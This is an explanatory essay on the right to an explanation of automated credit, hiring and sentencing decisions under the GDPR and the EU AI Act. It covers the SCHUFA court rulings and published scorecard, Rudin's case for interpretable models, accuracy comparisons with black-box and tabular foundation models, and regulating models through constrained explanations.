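Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organization can still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

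Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't mention explanations. The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duties of its own.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people find out what data an organization holds about them. If the organization makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22, it must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Suppose a lender's software refuses a man a loan. The lender could tell him that the software considers income, debts and payment record, and that missed payments count most. Or it could tell him that the software refused him because he missed two payments last spring. The dispute was about whether the first, general explanation was enough.

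Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR effectively created a right to explanation. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that the regulation gave no right to the reasons for an individual decision. They noted that the European Parliament had wanted to put such a right in the binding text, but the final version left it in a recital. They also pointed out that Articles 13 and 14 require "meaningful information" when an organization collects the data, before any decision exists, so the phrase could hardly refer to the reasons for one.

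Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use her rights, including the right to contest the decision. They added that a full account of how a system works, combined with her own data, would also explain her result. This holds for a scorecard, but most applicants could not work out their result from a full account of a boosted-tree model.

### When a score is a decision

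Credit bureaus also argued in their defence that they made no decisions. SCHUFA, the largest German bureau, sells scores to banks, shops and phone companies and holds data on about 68 million people. In 2014, under the law that preceded the GDPR, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let it keep its formula secret.

The case that changed this began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but would not disclose the weights. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

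In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the lender could not explain the score because it did not have the formula, and the credit bureau would have no duty to explain it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led the lender to refuse a loan.

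According to Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, a bureau whose score has this effect and the lender must therefore each fit one of the exceptions in Article 22. The person affected can also ask the bureau for information about the logic involved.

The ruling does not define how much reliance on a score counts as strong. It clearly covers a bank that refuses everyone with fewer than 700 points, but it may not cover one that weighs the score against income, savings and an interview. An applicant cannot tell which kind of bank refused her. This resembles the dispute over how much COMPAS influenced the sentence in Wisconsin. The federation of German consumer organizations, vzbv, has proposed a law under which scores would in principle count as decisive. Companies that refused someone because of a score would also have to tell her the score,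 who calculated it and what part it played.

### What the explanation must contain

The second ruling concerned an Austrian phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court had already found that the bureau broke the GDPR by failing to explain the assessment, but a court in Vienna still had to decide what information the bureau should hand over.

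CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* describes the Vienna court's demanding list of disclosures. The court wanted the customer to have the data behind each factor, the formula, the value the customer received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. Together, these amount to a scorecard with the customer's points filled in. The court also wanted a list of scores that other people had received under the same rule in the six months before and after. An expert could have used that list to test whether the bureau had disclosed the formula it actually used.

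The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the Court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an organization must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Providing the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

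If the bureau believes the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. The customer may get the information itself, whereas the Houston teachers won only the right not to be judged by a secret score.

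The court settled most of the dispute in favour of those who believed in a right to explanation. The words "actually applied" also require an explanation to be faithful to the model, so plausibility is not enough. However, the court did not say how to test this. A judge who receives the formula can appoint an expert to check it, but customers have to trust the summary if that is all they receive.

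Neither ruling requires an interpretable model. A company with boosted trees can change one fact in a customer's record, run the trees again and report what happened. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had recommended such explanations, known as counterfactuals, partly because a company can produce them without explaining how the model works internally. They are accurate, because they come from the model itself, but incomplete. A customer who falls 20 points short might pass by closing a credit card, staying another year at the same address or making several smaller changes, and the company chooses which of these to mention. With a points table, she could work out all of them.

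### SCHUFA publishes a points table

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score that people can calculate for themselves. It adds up points for 12 criteria, which mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists:

| Criterion | Maximum points | What earns the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | None |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past year | 117 | None |
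| Enquiries from outside banking, past year | 99 | None or one |
| Time at current address | 94 | 20 years |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | 15 years |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | 20 years |
| Instalment loans taken out, past year | 66 | None |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 61 | No loan, or a short term |
| Mortgage | 55 | Having one |
| Identity check | 38 | Completed |
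| Age of newest credit line | 36 | Two years, or no credit line |
| Record on instalment loans | 19 | A loan repaid as agreed |
| Total | 999 | |

A person with an unpaid default gets no score at all. Once she settles it, she receives 100 points for the first criterion, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two, according to Huertas. If she has 700 points in total on the day she settles and nothing else changes, she will have 735 after a year, 752 after two and 864 when the default stops counting, which takes up to three years. Scores from 642 to 708 are "acceptable", scores from 709 to 775 are "good" and anything higher is "excellent", so she can also predict when she will move up a class.

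SCHUFA's earlier scores used far more information. A consumer lawyer quoted in Leitz's *So funktioniert der neue Schufa-Score* puts the number of features at more than 250, while Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) gives about 100. The earlier scores relied on logistic regression, which also adds up weighted facts, so SCHUFA replaced a secret sum with a shorter, public one. This is weaker evidence than if SCHUFA had given up boosted trees or a neural network.

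The bureau also changed how enquiries affect the score. Under the old system, people could lose points for comparing offers from several banks, because each bank's enquiry counted separately. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, noted that SCHUFA had created a harmless type of enquiry for this purpose but that banks hardly used it. The new score counts several enquiries within 28 days as one. SCHUFA says enquiries now carry about 20% of the weight, down from 40% in its score for banks. This is consistent with the table, in which the two criteria for enquiries are worth 216 of the 999 points.

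### Did the rulings cause the change?

SCHUFA says it introduced the new score because people's use of credit had changed since it last revised its scores in 2016, and because they wanted more control over their data. It does not mention the courts, but Julia Gerhards, the consumer lawyer whom Leitz quotes, attributes the change to the ruling of February 2025.

Her explanation is incomplete, given the dates. Huertas notes that SCHUFA's business customers could already use the new score in April 2025, and a bureau could hardly design and test a national credit score in two months. The 2023 ruling is a more plausible cause, especially because that case had been pending since 2021, which gave SCHUFA time to prepare for a defeat. Huertas adds that SCHUFA calls its reforms voluntary, while commentators thought the rulings had made greater transparency practically unavoidable.

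The rulings required an explanation but did not require a model with 12 criteria. SCHUFA could have kept its old scores and sent people counterfactuals. But it says that reducing the number of scores and criteria allowed it to open the formula to everyone. If so, a duty to explain led a large company to simplify its model because a simpler one was easier to explain, although SCHUFA also had its reputation to consider. None of the US laws on credit, insurance or medical software has produced such a clear example.

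There is no good public measure of how much this reduced accuracy. According to Huertas, SCHUFA says the new score still predicts defaults well and that its customers' tests confirm this. It also reports that 83% of people stayed in the same class, while 9% moved up and 8% moved down. These percentages show how often the old and new scores agree, not how well either predicts defaults. Suppose 2% of people will default. The new score could have moved nearly all of them up a class, which would make it much worse for lenders, or nearly all of them down, which would make it much better. SCHUFA's percentages are compatible with both.

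### Who uses the readable score

SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about 25% of the companies that had bought its industry scores were using the new one, including only eight of its 100 largest score customers. SCHUFA expected about 50% of customers and 25 of the largest 100 to be using it by the end of 2026. The old scores remain available until the end of 2028, and banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch. A person can therefore study her points in SCHUFA's app while her bank refuses her because of an older score that she can't recalculate.

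Some companies buy information from SCHUFA beyond its main score. In September 2026, *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the broadcaster NDR revealed that SCHUFA had been selling a separate mortgage score since summer 2025 without showing it to consumers, according to *Bericht*, a German news summary. Lenders used the mortgage score about 300 times a week, compared with 300,000 for the new main score. Hesse adds that some large customers can get data drawn from a pool of 40 criteria.

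SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score. It wanted to reduce about 50 scores to a few, with the new score accounting for just over 80% by 2028. It said it would publish the mortgage score's criteria once that score became relevant to consumers, but it could not say how companies used the extra data.

These sales are small so far, but they show how a lender could get around a readable score. It could buy the twelve-criteria score, add 40 other facts and feed everything into its own boosted-tree model. Huertas advises financial firms to check whether they need more data or their own models now that the score contains less detail. The lender would still have to explain its decision, but it could no longer rely on the published table to do so.

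Publishing the table did not satisfy everyone it affected either. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) describes complaints that consumer advice centres received between March and May. The cases were chosen because they were striking, so they do not show how common such problems are. Several people said their scores had fallen although nothing in their finances had changed, and some received only general answers when they asked why. Others understood the criteria and objected to them, including one man who asked what his home had to do with his finances.

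Another man had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but a score of 695, which is only "acceptable". This is partly because none of the 12 criteria in the table measures savings or income, while a mortgage alone would have given him 55 more points and moved him up to "good". He could reasonably think the calculation absurd even though it is transparent.

The score also rewards long histories. Time at an address and the ages of the oldest bank contract and credit card are together worth up to 244 points, nearly as much as a clean payment record. A 22-year-old complained that the score treated ordinary facts of being young as signs of risk. He may be right that this is unfair even if SCHUFA is right that these facts predict default. As with US insurance tables, being able to read the model let people have this argument but did not settle it.

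A new section of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, due to apply from November 2026, will set further rules on which data a bureau may use and on the transparency of scores and their data, according to vzbv. Litigation also continues, and the Federal Court of Justice held a hearing about the SCHUFA score in October 2026 (Hartmann, 2026, *Schufa*).

### What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

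The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and places its strictest other duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance, but not car insurance. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys a credit model from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

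Article 13 sets out what the provider owes the deployer. Under its first paragraph, the provider must design the system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The second requires clear and complete instructions. The third lists what they must contain, including:

- the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks;
- where applicable, its technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output;
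- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and details of the data it needs;
- changes that the provider has planned in advance;
- the measures for human oversight, including any that help deployers interpret the output;
- the maintenance it needs.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight measures must be in proportion to the risk, and the provider can build them into the system or leave them to the deployer. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for problems, interpret the output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

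A bank could probably meet much of this by training a loan officer, giving her the Shapley values and letting her overrule the model. The medical experiments described earlier suggest she would still miss many of the model's mistakes.

The person affected has no claim under either article. Her right to an explanation comes from Article 86 of the AI Act, which applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure such as power and water supplies. The decision must have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

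Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not require the decision to be solely automated. Suppose a recruiter uses software to rank 200 applicants and reads only the top 20 applications. Even if she makes every final choice herself, a rejected applicant could ask what part the ranking played. But the recruiter could describe the software's role and the main elements of her decision without explaining how the software calculated the ranking.

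Article 86(2) allows exceptions to the right to explanation under EU or national law, and Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where EU law does not already provide it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that this excludes credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive already entitles borrowers to an explanation of the assessment, including the logic of any automated processing and its effect on the decision.

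Górski also argues that technical explanations are not enough. A borrower who learns that her age contributed 40% to a refusal still doesn't know whether the lender was allowed to count it. He wants the right to explanation to include a legal justification. The directive partly supports this by requiring lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a borrower's finances, in proportion to the loan. A lender that relied on how long someone had lived at an address might have to show why that was relevant, which a US lender would not have to do.

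Article 50 is also about transparency, but it has a different purpose. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it covers AI that talks to people, synthetic content, systems that recognize emotions or sort people by physical features, and deepfakes or AI-written text on matters of public interest. It could require a bank to tell a customer that she is chatting with a machine, but it would not require the bank to explain why it refused her a loan.

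### Does Article 13 require interpretable models?

The strict reading relies on the first paragraph, which requires the provider to design transparency into the system's operation, so an explanation added afterwards might not be enough. Recital 72 supports this reading, since under it the design should let deployers understand how the system works. A bank that relies on an unfaithful post-hoc explanation has not interpreted the output correctly. On this view, a provider might have to use an interpretable model, at least where one would work well enough.

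The looser reading is that deployers can interpret a system's output, as the Act requires, without following its calculation. The Act requires only "sufficient" transparency, of an "appropriate" type and degree. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which suggests that some lawful systems lack this ability. Article 14 refers to available interpretation tools and methods, which would seem to include tools for calculating Shapley values. Górski similarly describes both articles as giving deployers the tools and knowledge to interpret a system's output.

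The drafting history also supports the looser reading. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that providers use all technical means available, given the state of the art, to make the output interpretable, but the final Act left this out.

The strongest argument against reading Article 13 as a general requirement for interpretable models is that the Act regulates face recognition systems, which rely on neural networks. Legislators would hardly have written a rule for confirming matches from these systems if Article 13 already prohibited the systems themselves. A court could still expect more from a credit model than from face recognition, because a points table is a realistic alternative for credit. But Article 13 does not require providers to compare their model with a simpler one.

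Interpretable models may still have a legal advantage, because some of them may not count as AI under the Act. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude some established methods, including uses of logistic regression that do not go beyond basic data processing. The guidelines are not binding, and it is unclear how they apply to credit scores, which the Act expressly lists as high-risk. If a simple scorecard falls outside the definition, a lender could avoid Articles 13, 14 and 86 by using one. Applicants would then lose the Act's right to an explanation, though the GDPR would still apply.

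### The 2026 delay

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

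Some existing systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that type without new duties until it significantly changes the design. A provider with an opaque model therefore has a reason to release it before December 2027 and leave it unchanged, although a credit model that nobody updates will gradually get worse. Whether retraining a model on new data counts as a change of design could matter a great deal.

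Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A standard on transparency could therefore settle the argument over Article 13 in practice. If Shapley values satisfied that standard, few providers would build an interpretable model for legal reasons alone. The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start only after it confirmed that standards were available, but Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on fixed dates. The duties could therefore begin before the standards are finished.

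Whether Article 86 already applies is unsettled. The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its original start date of 2 August 2026 has passed. A rejected job applicant could argue that legislators listed what they wanted to postpone and did not include her right to an explanation. She could also point out that the article refers directly to Annex III, which names hiring.

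An employer could answer that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. Those rules also exempt some listed systems that pose little risk, so applying Article 86 without them could extend the right to systems the Act meant to leave out. The employer could add that the provider does not yet have to supply the information needed for an explanation. The employer seems to have the slightly better argument on the wording, but a court could still decide that the classification rules merely define a term and can be used for that purpose now.

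Until a court rules on this, people refused a job or a flat will have to rely mainly on the GDPR, which may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. A decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal, which is separate from the Omnibus that became law in July, would make it easier for lenders to justify refusing people automatically, but those people could still contest the refusal and ask for the logic involved. It would also let organizations reject access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might try to use this against a refused applicant who wanted an explanation in order to sue.

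## Since 2019: the proposal to ban black boxes where a simple model does as well

The EU AI Act lets a company sell an opaque credit model without checking whether a simple one would predict defaults just as well. Rudin, the computer scientist who objects to post-hoc explanations, proposed two rules in 2019 that would make companies check.

The stricter rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Rudin suggests that selling a black box in that situation could count as false advertising. The weaker rule would let a company introduce a black box but require it to report how accurate interpretable methods were. The company would at least have to try those methods, and buyers could see what they gained by giving up transparency.

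Rudin expects the strict rule to stop companies from selling secret models that predict rearrest, and possibly some that score credit. Those companies would lose income because nobody pays per use for a points table that anyone can copy. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and then publishing the model, an arrangement that might attract academics and charitable foundations. She concedes that a rule applied too broadly could drive companies away from problems that machine learning might help solve.

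*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, restates the strict rule so that a company must prove, before using a black box, that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. This puts a heavier burden of proof on the company than Rudin's original wording, under which a critic could have the black box banned by producing an equally good simple model. The survey predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for high-stakes decisions.

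Rudin also wants shorter models for practical reasons. If clerks mistype 1% of the 130 or more answers that COMPAS needs, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. A defendant's lawyer could check the two or three facts in a short rule list in a minute. A judge also has to combine the score with facts outside it. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this, though they would notice the omission if they could read the model.

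### Why a good simple model may exist

Rudin's optimism rests on the idea that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy is close to the best, for example within one percentage point. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read.

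*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) connects this to noise, the part of an outcome that the data cannot predict. Suppose 1,000 borrowers have identical credit files, and 200 of them will default because of illness or divorce. A model that predicts repayment for all of them will be wrong 200 times, and a more complex model cannot do better. Complexity can help only with differences recorded in the files. In noisy data, the finer differences are hard to distinguish from chance, so the gain on new borrowers is often small.

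*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) sets out two conditions the argument needs: the data must be noisy enough, and simple models must be able to imitate complex ones closely. Much of the argument rests on the second condition. If risk depends heavily on particular combinations of facts, a points table may be unable to imitate any of the good models, however many there are. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) likewise proves that simpler models exist among the good ones only under stated assumptions, and even when such a model exists, it still has to be found.

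Rudin offers a practical sign that the set of good models is large. If random forests, neural networks and other very different methods all do about equally well on the same data, many good models probably exist. A regulator could check this before anyone had found a simple model.

A company looking for a simple model will generally lose accuracy if it approximates a black box it has already chosen, according to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024). It should instead fit the simple model to real outcomes, as Henckaerts and colleagues did when they calculated their insurance multipliers from actual claims.

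Under the Rashomon effect, two equally accurate models can disagree about the same applicant. Rudin values the freedom this gives experts to choose a model they understand. But the lender's choice of model may also decide whether an applicant near the cutoff gets the loan.

### The evidence from 2018

Rudin compares COMPAS with the short rule list about age, sex and previous offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and false predictions. The software that wrote the list, CORELS, looks for the list with the lowest value of

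share of cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS uses theorems to discard large groups of lists that cannot be the best by this formula, so it can prove its answer is the best without trying every list. On the Florida data this took less than a minute.

Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that a rule list can match the best machine learning. Rudin cites other studies in which complex and interpretable methods predicted rearrest about equally well. COMPAS is still a reasonable comparison for her proposed rule, because it is the product courts were using.

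The other well-known case is a 2018 contest run by FICO, the credit-score company. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model, which calculates separate contributions and sums them, and won the FICO Recognition Prize. She reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on the contest data. Her report covers one dataset and comes from a contestant, but it counts against the organizers' assumption that entrants would need a black box.

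Contests also miss how readable models help people find mistakes in the data, because every entrant works with the same fixed dataset. Rudin once helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, different methods performed within 1% of each other. Because the team could interpret the results, they found mistakes in the data and in their own assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the method did.

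### How much accuracy do simple models lose?

Results for credit vary widely. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods. In that comparison, ensembles, which combine many models, consistently gained 3 to 5 points on a ranking measure where guessing scores 50 out of 100.

In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), the economists Blattner, Nelson and Spiess found a much smaller gap in US credit bureau files. Boosted trees scored 86.7 on the same measure and logistic regression 86.3, so the trees would rank about five more pairs of borrowers correctly in every 1,000. Random forests and neural networks scored between 85.0 and 86.4. Because the researchers had prepared 518 variables for each person, the result supports Rudin's claim that carefully preparing the data narrows the gap.

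But nobody can take in 518 variables at once. The study also measured how well shorter models predicted repayment, using the average squared error. If a model predicts a 90% chance that a borrower will repay, the squared error is 0.01 if she repays and 0.81 if she defaults.

| Model | Variables | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 518 | 0.0934 |
| Logistic regression | 518 | 0.0955 |
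| Logistic regression on a commercial credit score | 1 | 0.1031 |
| Linear regression | 5 | 0.1103 |

Replacing the trees with a logistic regression raised the error by only 2%, while cutting the model to five variables raised it by 18%. In these data, then, most of the loss came from making the model short, not from making it additive. A scorecard with 15 or 20 factors would probably fall somewhere in between. (The single commercial score did better than the five variables because its seller had already combined many facts in it.)

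Additive models can also use curves. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each factor and adds up the results, so a reader can see how the risk changes with age, for example. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls the method's accuracy competitive with that of boosted trees and random forests on several standard datasets, though the benchmark comes from the method's own documentation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate comparison of additive models as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

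However, boosted trees are no longer the strongest black boxes for tables. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained on large collections of tables, many of them artificial. A lender gives such a network its past loans, their outcomes and a new application, and the network makes a prediction without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of default data. The tabular foundation models TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 had the best average results, with the largest gains where data were scarce or defaults were rare.

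LightGBM, a method that uses boosted trees, fell quickly in one public ranking. A tuned version came third when *TabArena* (2025) introduced the ranking, which compared methods on 51 datasets. By October 2026 it was 25th of 99, according to *TabAbax* (2026), a report by the developers of a rival network. Google's TabFM was sixth, 371 rating points ahead of LightGBM. By the formula in *TabPFN-3* (2026), that gap means TabFM should do better than LightGBM on about 89% of datasets.

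The networks often beat boosted trees, but not by much. On average, the best method for each dataset had 17% less error than LightGBM, but a company could expect to gain less, because it would have to choose a method before knowing which would do best. *TabTune* (2025) puts the networks' advantage over boosted trees at between 1.5 and 4 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the comparison.

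If additive models roughly match boosted trees, and the new networks beat boosted trees, simple models probably now trail the best black boxes by a few points on many tabular datasets. This inference combines results from different datasets, so it is only a rough guide. The gap may be smaller for noisy outcomes such as rearrest. *TabAbax* reports that hard-to-predict examples were removed from its network's training data and warns that the network may do less well on noisy real data as a result. Even so, Rudin's premise that simple models are equally accurate is less safe now than it was in 2019.

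These networks are also harder to inspect than boosted trees. The prediction for one applicant depends on the records of other borrowers that the lender supplies with her application, so an examiner would need those records as well as the network to reproduce the prediction.

### Images and free text

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income. A single pixel means almost nothing by itself, so a points table for pixels would be neither accurate nor readable. Baesens and colleagues call deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, the uncontested leader for language and images. They add that it can help lenders use information from text, though it has done less well on ordinary credit tables.

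For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of earlier ones. To identify a sparrow, such a network compares its head, throat and feathers with stored examples and adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues built them from. A user can see which examples affected the result and by how much, but not why the network scored two throats as similar, because an ordinary neural network still makes that comparison.

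Rudin would call this model interpretable, but nobody can follow its whole calculation. If a legislature counted only models that a person can follow in full, her rule would not affect most image software, because no such model performs as well. If it used her broader definition, a company selling software for reading X-rays might have to show that a network of this kind could not match its product.

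Developers can sometimes convert text into a table first. For example, software could record whether a doctor's note mentions chest pain, and a points table could use that answer to calculate a score. The points table would be readable, but a mistake in reading the note would still affect the score.

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that interpretable methods cannot adequately model many real problems. It also cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average. These are good objections to banning all black boxes in medicine, but not to Rudin's rule as she worded it, which applies only where a simple model performs as well as a black box.

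### Regulating the explanation instead

Blattner and colleagues argue that a regulator can often do better by allowing a complex model, even if she can't understand it. In their theory, the lender wants the most accurate predictions, while the regulator also cares about outcomes such as differences between racial groups or losses in a recession. She sees only a short explanation of the model, a linear regression that summarizes how its predictions vary with a few facts.

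She can require a model simple enough for the explanation to describe completely. This gives her full control, but the model ignores most of the available information. Or she can allow a complex model and dictate only the numbers in its explanation. The lender must then follow her wishes in the part of the model that the explanation covers, but can do as it likes with the rest.

One of the paper's examples concerns loans secured on a home. Having such a loan is a good sign while the economy is strong but a bad sign in a recession, which worries the regulator. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are four equally common types of applicant, and that she can check only the average predicted risk for people with a past default and the average for people without one.

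| Predicted risk of default | No past default, no home loan | No past default, home loan | Past default, no home loan | Past default, home loan | Average squared difference from regulator's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's ideal | 4% | 8% | 16% | 28% | 0 |
| Simple model that uses only past default | 6% | 6% | 22% | 22% | 20 |
| Complex model, lender mostly agrees with her | 5% | 7% | 18% | 26% | 2.5 |
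| Complex model, lender strongly disagrees | 8% | 4% | 24% | 20% | 40 |

All of these models pass her check, because the averages are always 6% without a past default and 22% with one. If the lender mostly agrees with her, the complex model is much closer to her ideal than the simple one, but if the lender treats home loans as a good sign, the simple model is better for her.

Blattner and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the two sides want different predictions, the regulator does better with a complex model and a constrained explanation if and only if

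min over β of E[(f − f* − xβ)²] < min over β of E[(f* − xβ)²]

Here f is the lender's preferred prediction, f* is the regulator's, x is the set of facts in the explanation or simple model, and β is the set of weights on those facts. E means the average over applicants. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the explanation misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal that a simple model misses. Full transparency is therefore the better policy only if the regulator's ideal is at least as easy to summarize in a few facts as her disagreement with the lender. This usually requires either a severe conflict between them or a problem that a simple model handles well.

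If both parties agree on everyone's risk but care about different groups of people, such as a software company's typical patients and one hospital's patients, a flexible model can be accurate for both groups at once. In this theory, a limit on complexity then only makes predictions worse.

### A test on credit bureau files

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on 80% of the files to predict default within 24 months and tested them on the rest. They estimated each person's race and ethnicity from names and addresses. The imaginary lender approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repayment.

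They tried two explanations, each with five variables. The general one used the variables that best predicted repayment. The targeted one used the variables, such as the average credit card limit, that best predicted whether someone belonged to a minority. The regulator then set the weights that the lender's model had to show in the explanation.

| Lender's model | Approval gap between majority and minority applicants | Average squared error |
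|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no constraint | 4.55 percentage points | 0.0934 |
| Five-variable linear regression | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Boosted trees, general explanation constrained | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted explanation constrained | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The targeted constraint almost eliminated the gap, and the trees still predicted repayment better than the five-variable model. But a five-variable model is a weak benchmark. A lender could have matched the constrained trees' average error with a single commercial score. The study does not report the effect of applying the same constraint to the 518-variable logistic regression, which was almost as accurate as the trees.

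A second test assumed a regulator who cared only about errors in a recession. The researchers added 50,000 rejected applicants and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in a recession. The targeted constraint reduced the trees' error in a recession from 0.1778 to 0.1555, but raised their error in good times from 0.0932 to 0.1246, which was worse than the 0.1044 of the lender's own five-variable model. Both the lender and the regulator were still better off than with the five-variable model that the regulator would have chosen.

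These results are a good argument against requiring very short models everywhere. They are a weaker argument against Rudin's rule, which would have allowed the trees because the five-variable model predicted worse. The method also requires a regulator who knows what she and the lender disagree about, has the data and can set the weights before the lender uses the model, but US lenders don't need anyone's approval for a new model. A refused applicant also learns nothing from a regression that describes the average effect of five variables across all applicants.

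### When the developer supplies the explanation

The lender in this theory has its own aims but does not try to deceive anyone. A developer who wants to hide something has more options. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can manipulate two popular explanation methods. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's behavior around one case, and SHAP estimates Shapley values.

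Both methods run the model on altered records, and some of these describe people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. A dishonest developer can add a program that recognizes such records, so that the model discriminates against real applicants but gives harmless answers for the artificial ones. The explanation then mostly reflects the harmless answers. Researchers have proposed defences, including one in *SHLIME* (2025), but a regulator who depends on a defence must keep up with new attacks.

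This trick would not work in the same way on the regressions in Blattner's study, because a regulator can calculate them from predictions about real people. The regulator would still miss anything the chosen variables left out, as with the lender who strongly disagrees in the table of home loans.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a developer can, without any trick, choose an explanation that neither the applicant nor an examiner can successfully contest, because no single explanation of a black box is the correct one. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation of credit refusals, for example, the main reason for refusing one woman was either late payments or heavy card use, depending on the comparison group. A lender that knew its records of her card use were unreliable could choose the comparison group that made late payments the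 main reason.

Blattner's proposal is more convincing for inspections by a well-equipped regulator than for explanations to the public. A regulator who has the model and the data can choose the test and keep it secret until the lender has finished its model. When a lender sends a refusal letter, it chooses the method and the comparison, and the applicant sees only the result.

### Do people find more mistakes in readable models?

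One argument for banning black boxes is that people will notice errors in a model they can read. The experiments give this little support. Seeing the formula made people worse at spotting a model's bad estimates of apartment prices, and post-hoc explanations barely helped doctors reading chest X-rays resist biased predictions.

But those people were judging single cases with a finished model. The experts in Rudin's electrical grid project examined a model while building it and could go back to the data. Insurance reviewers can likewise study a whole table at once.

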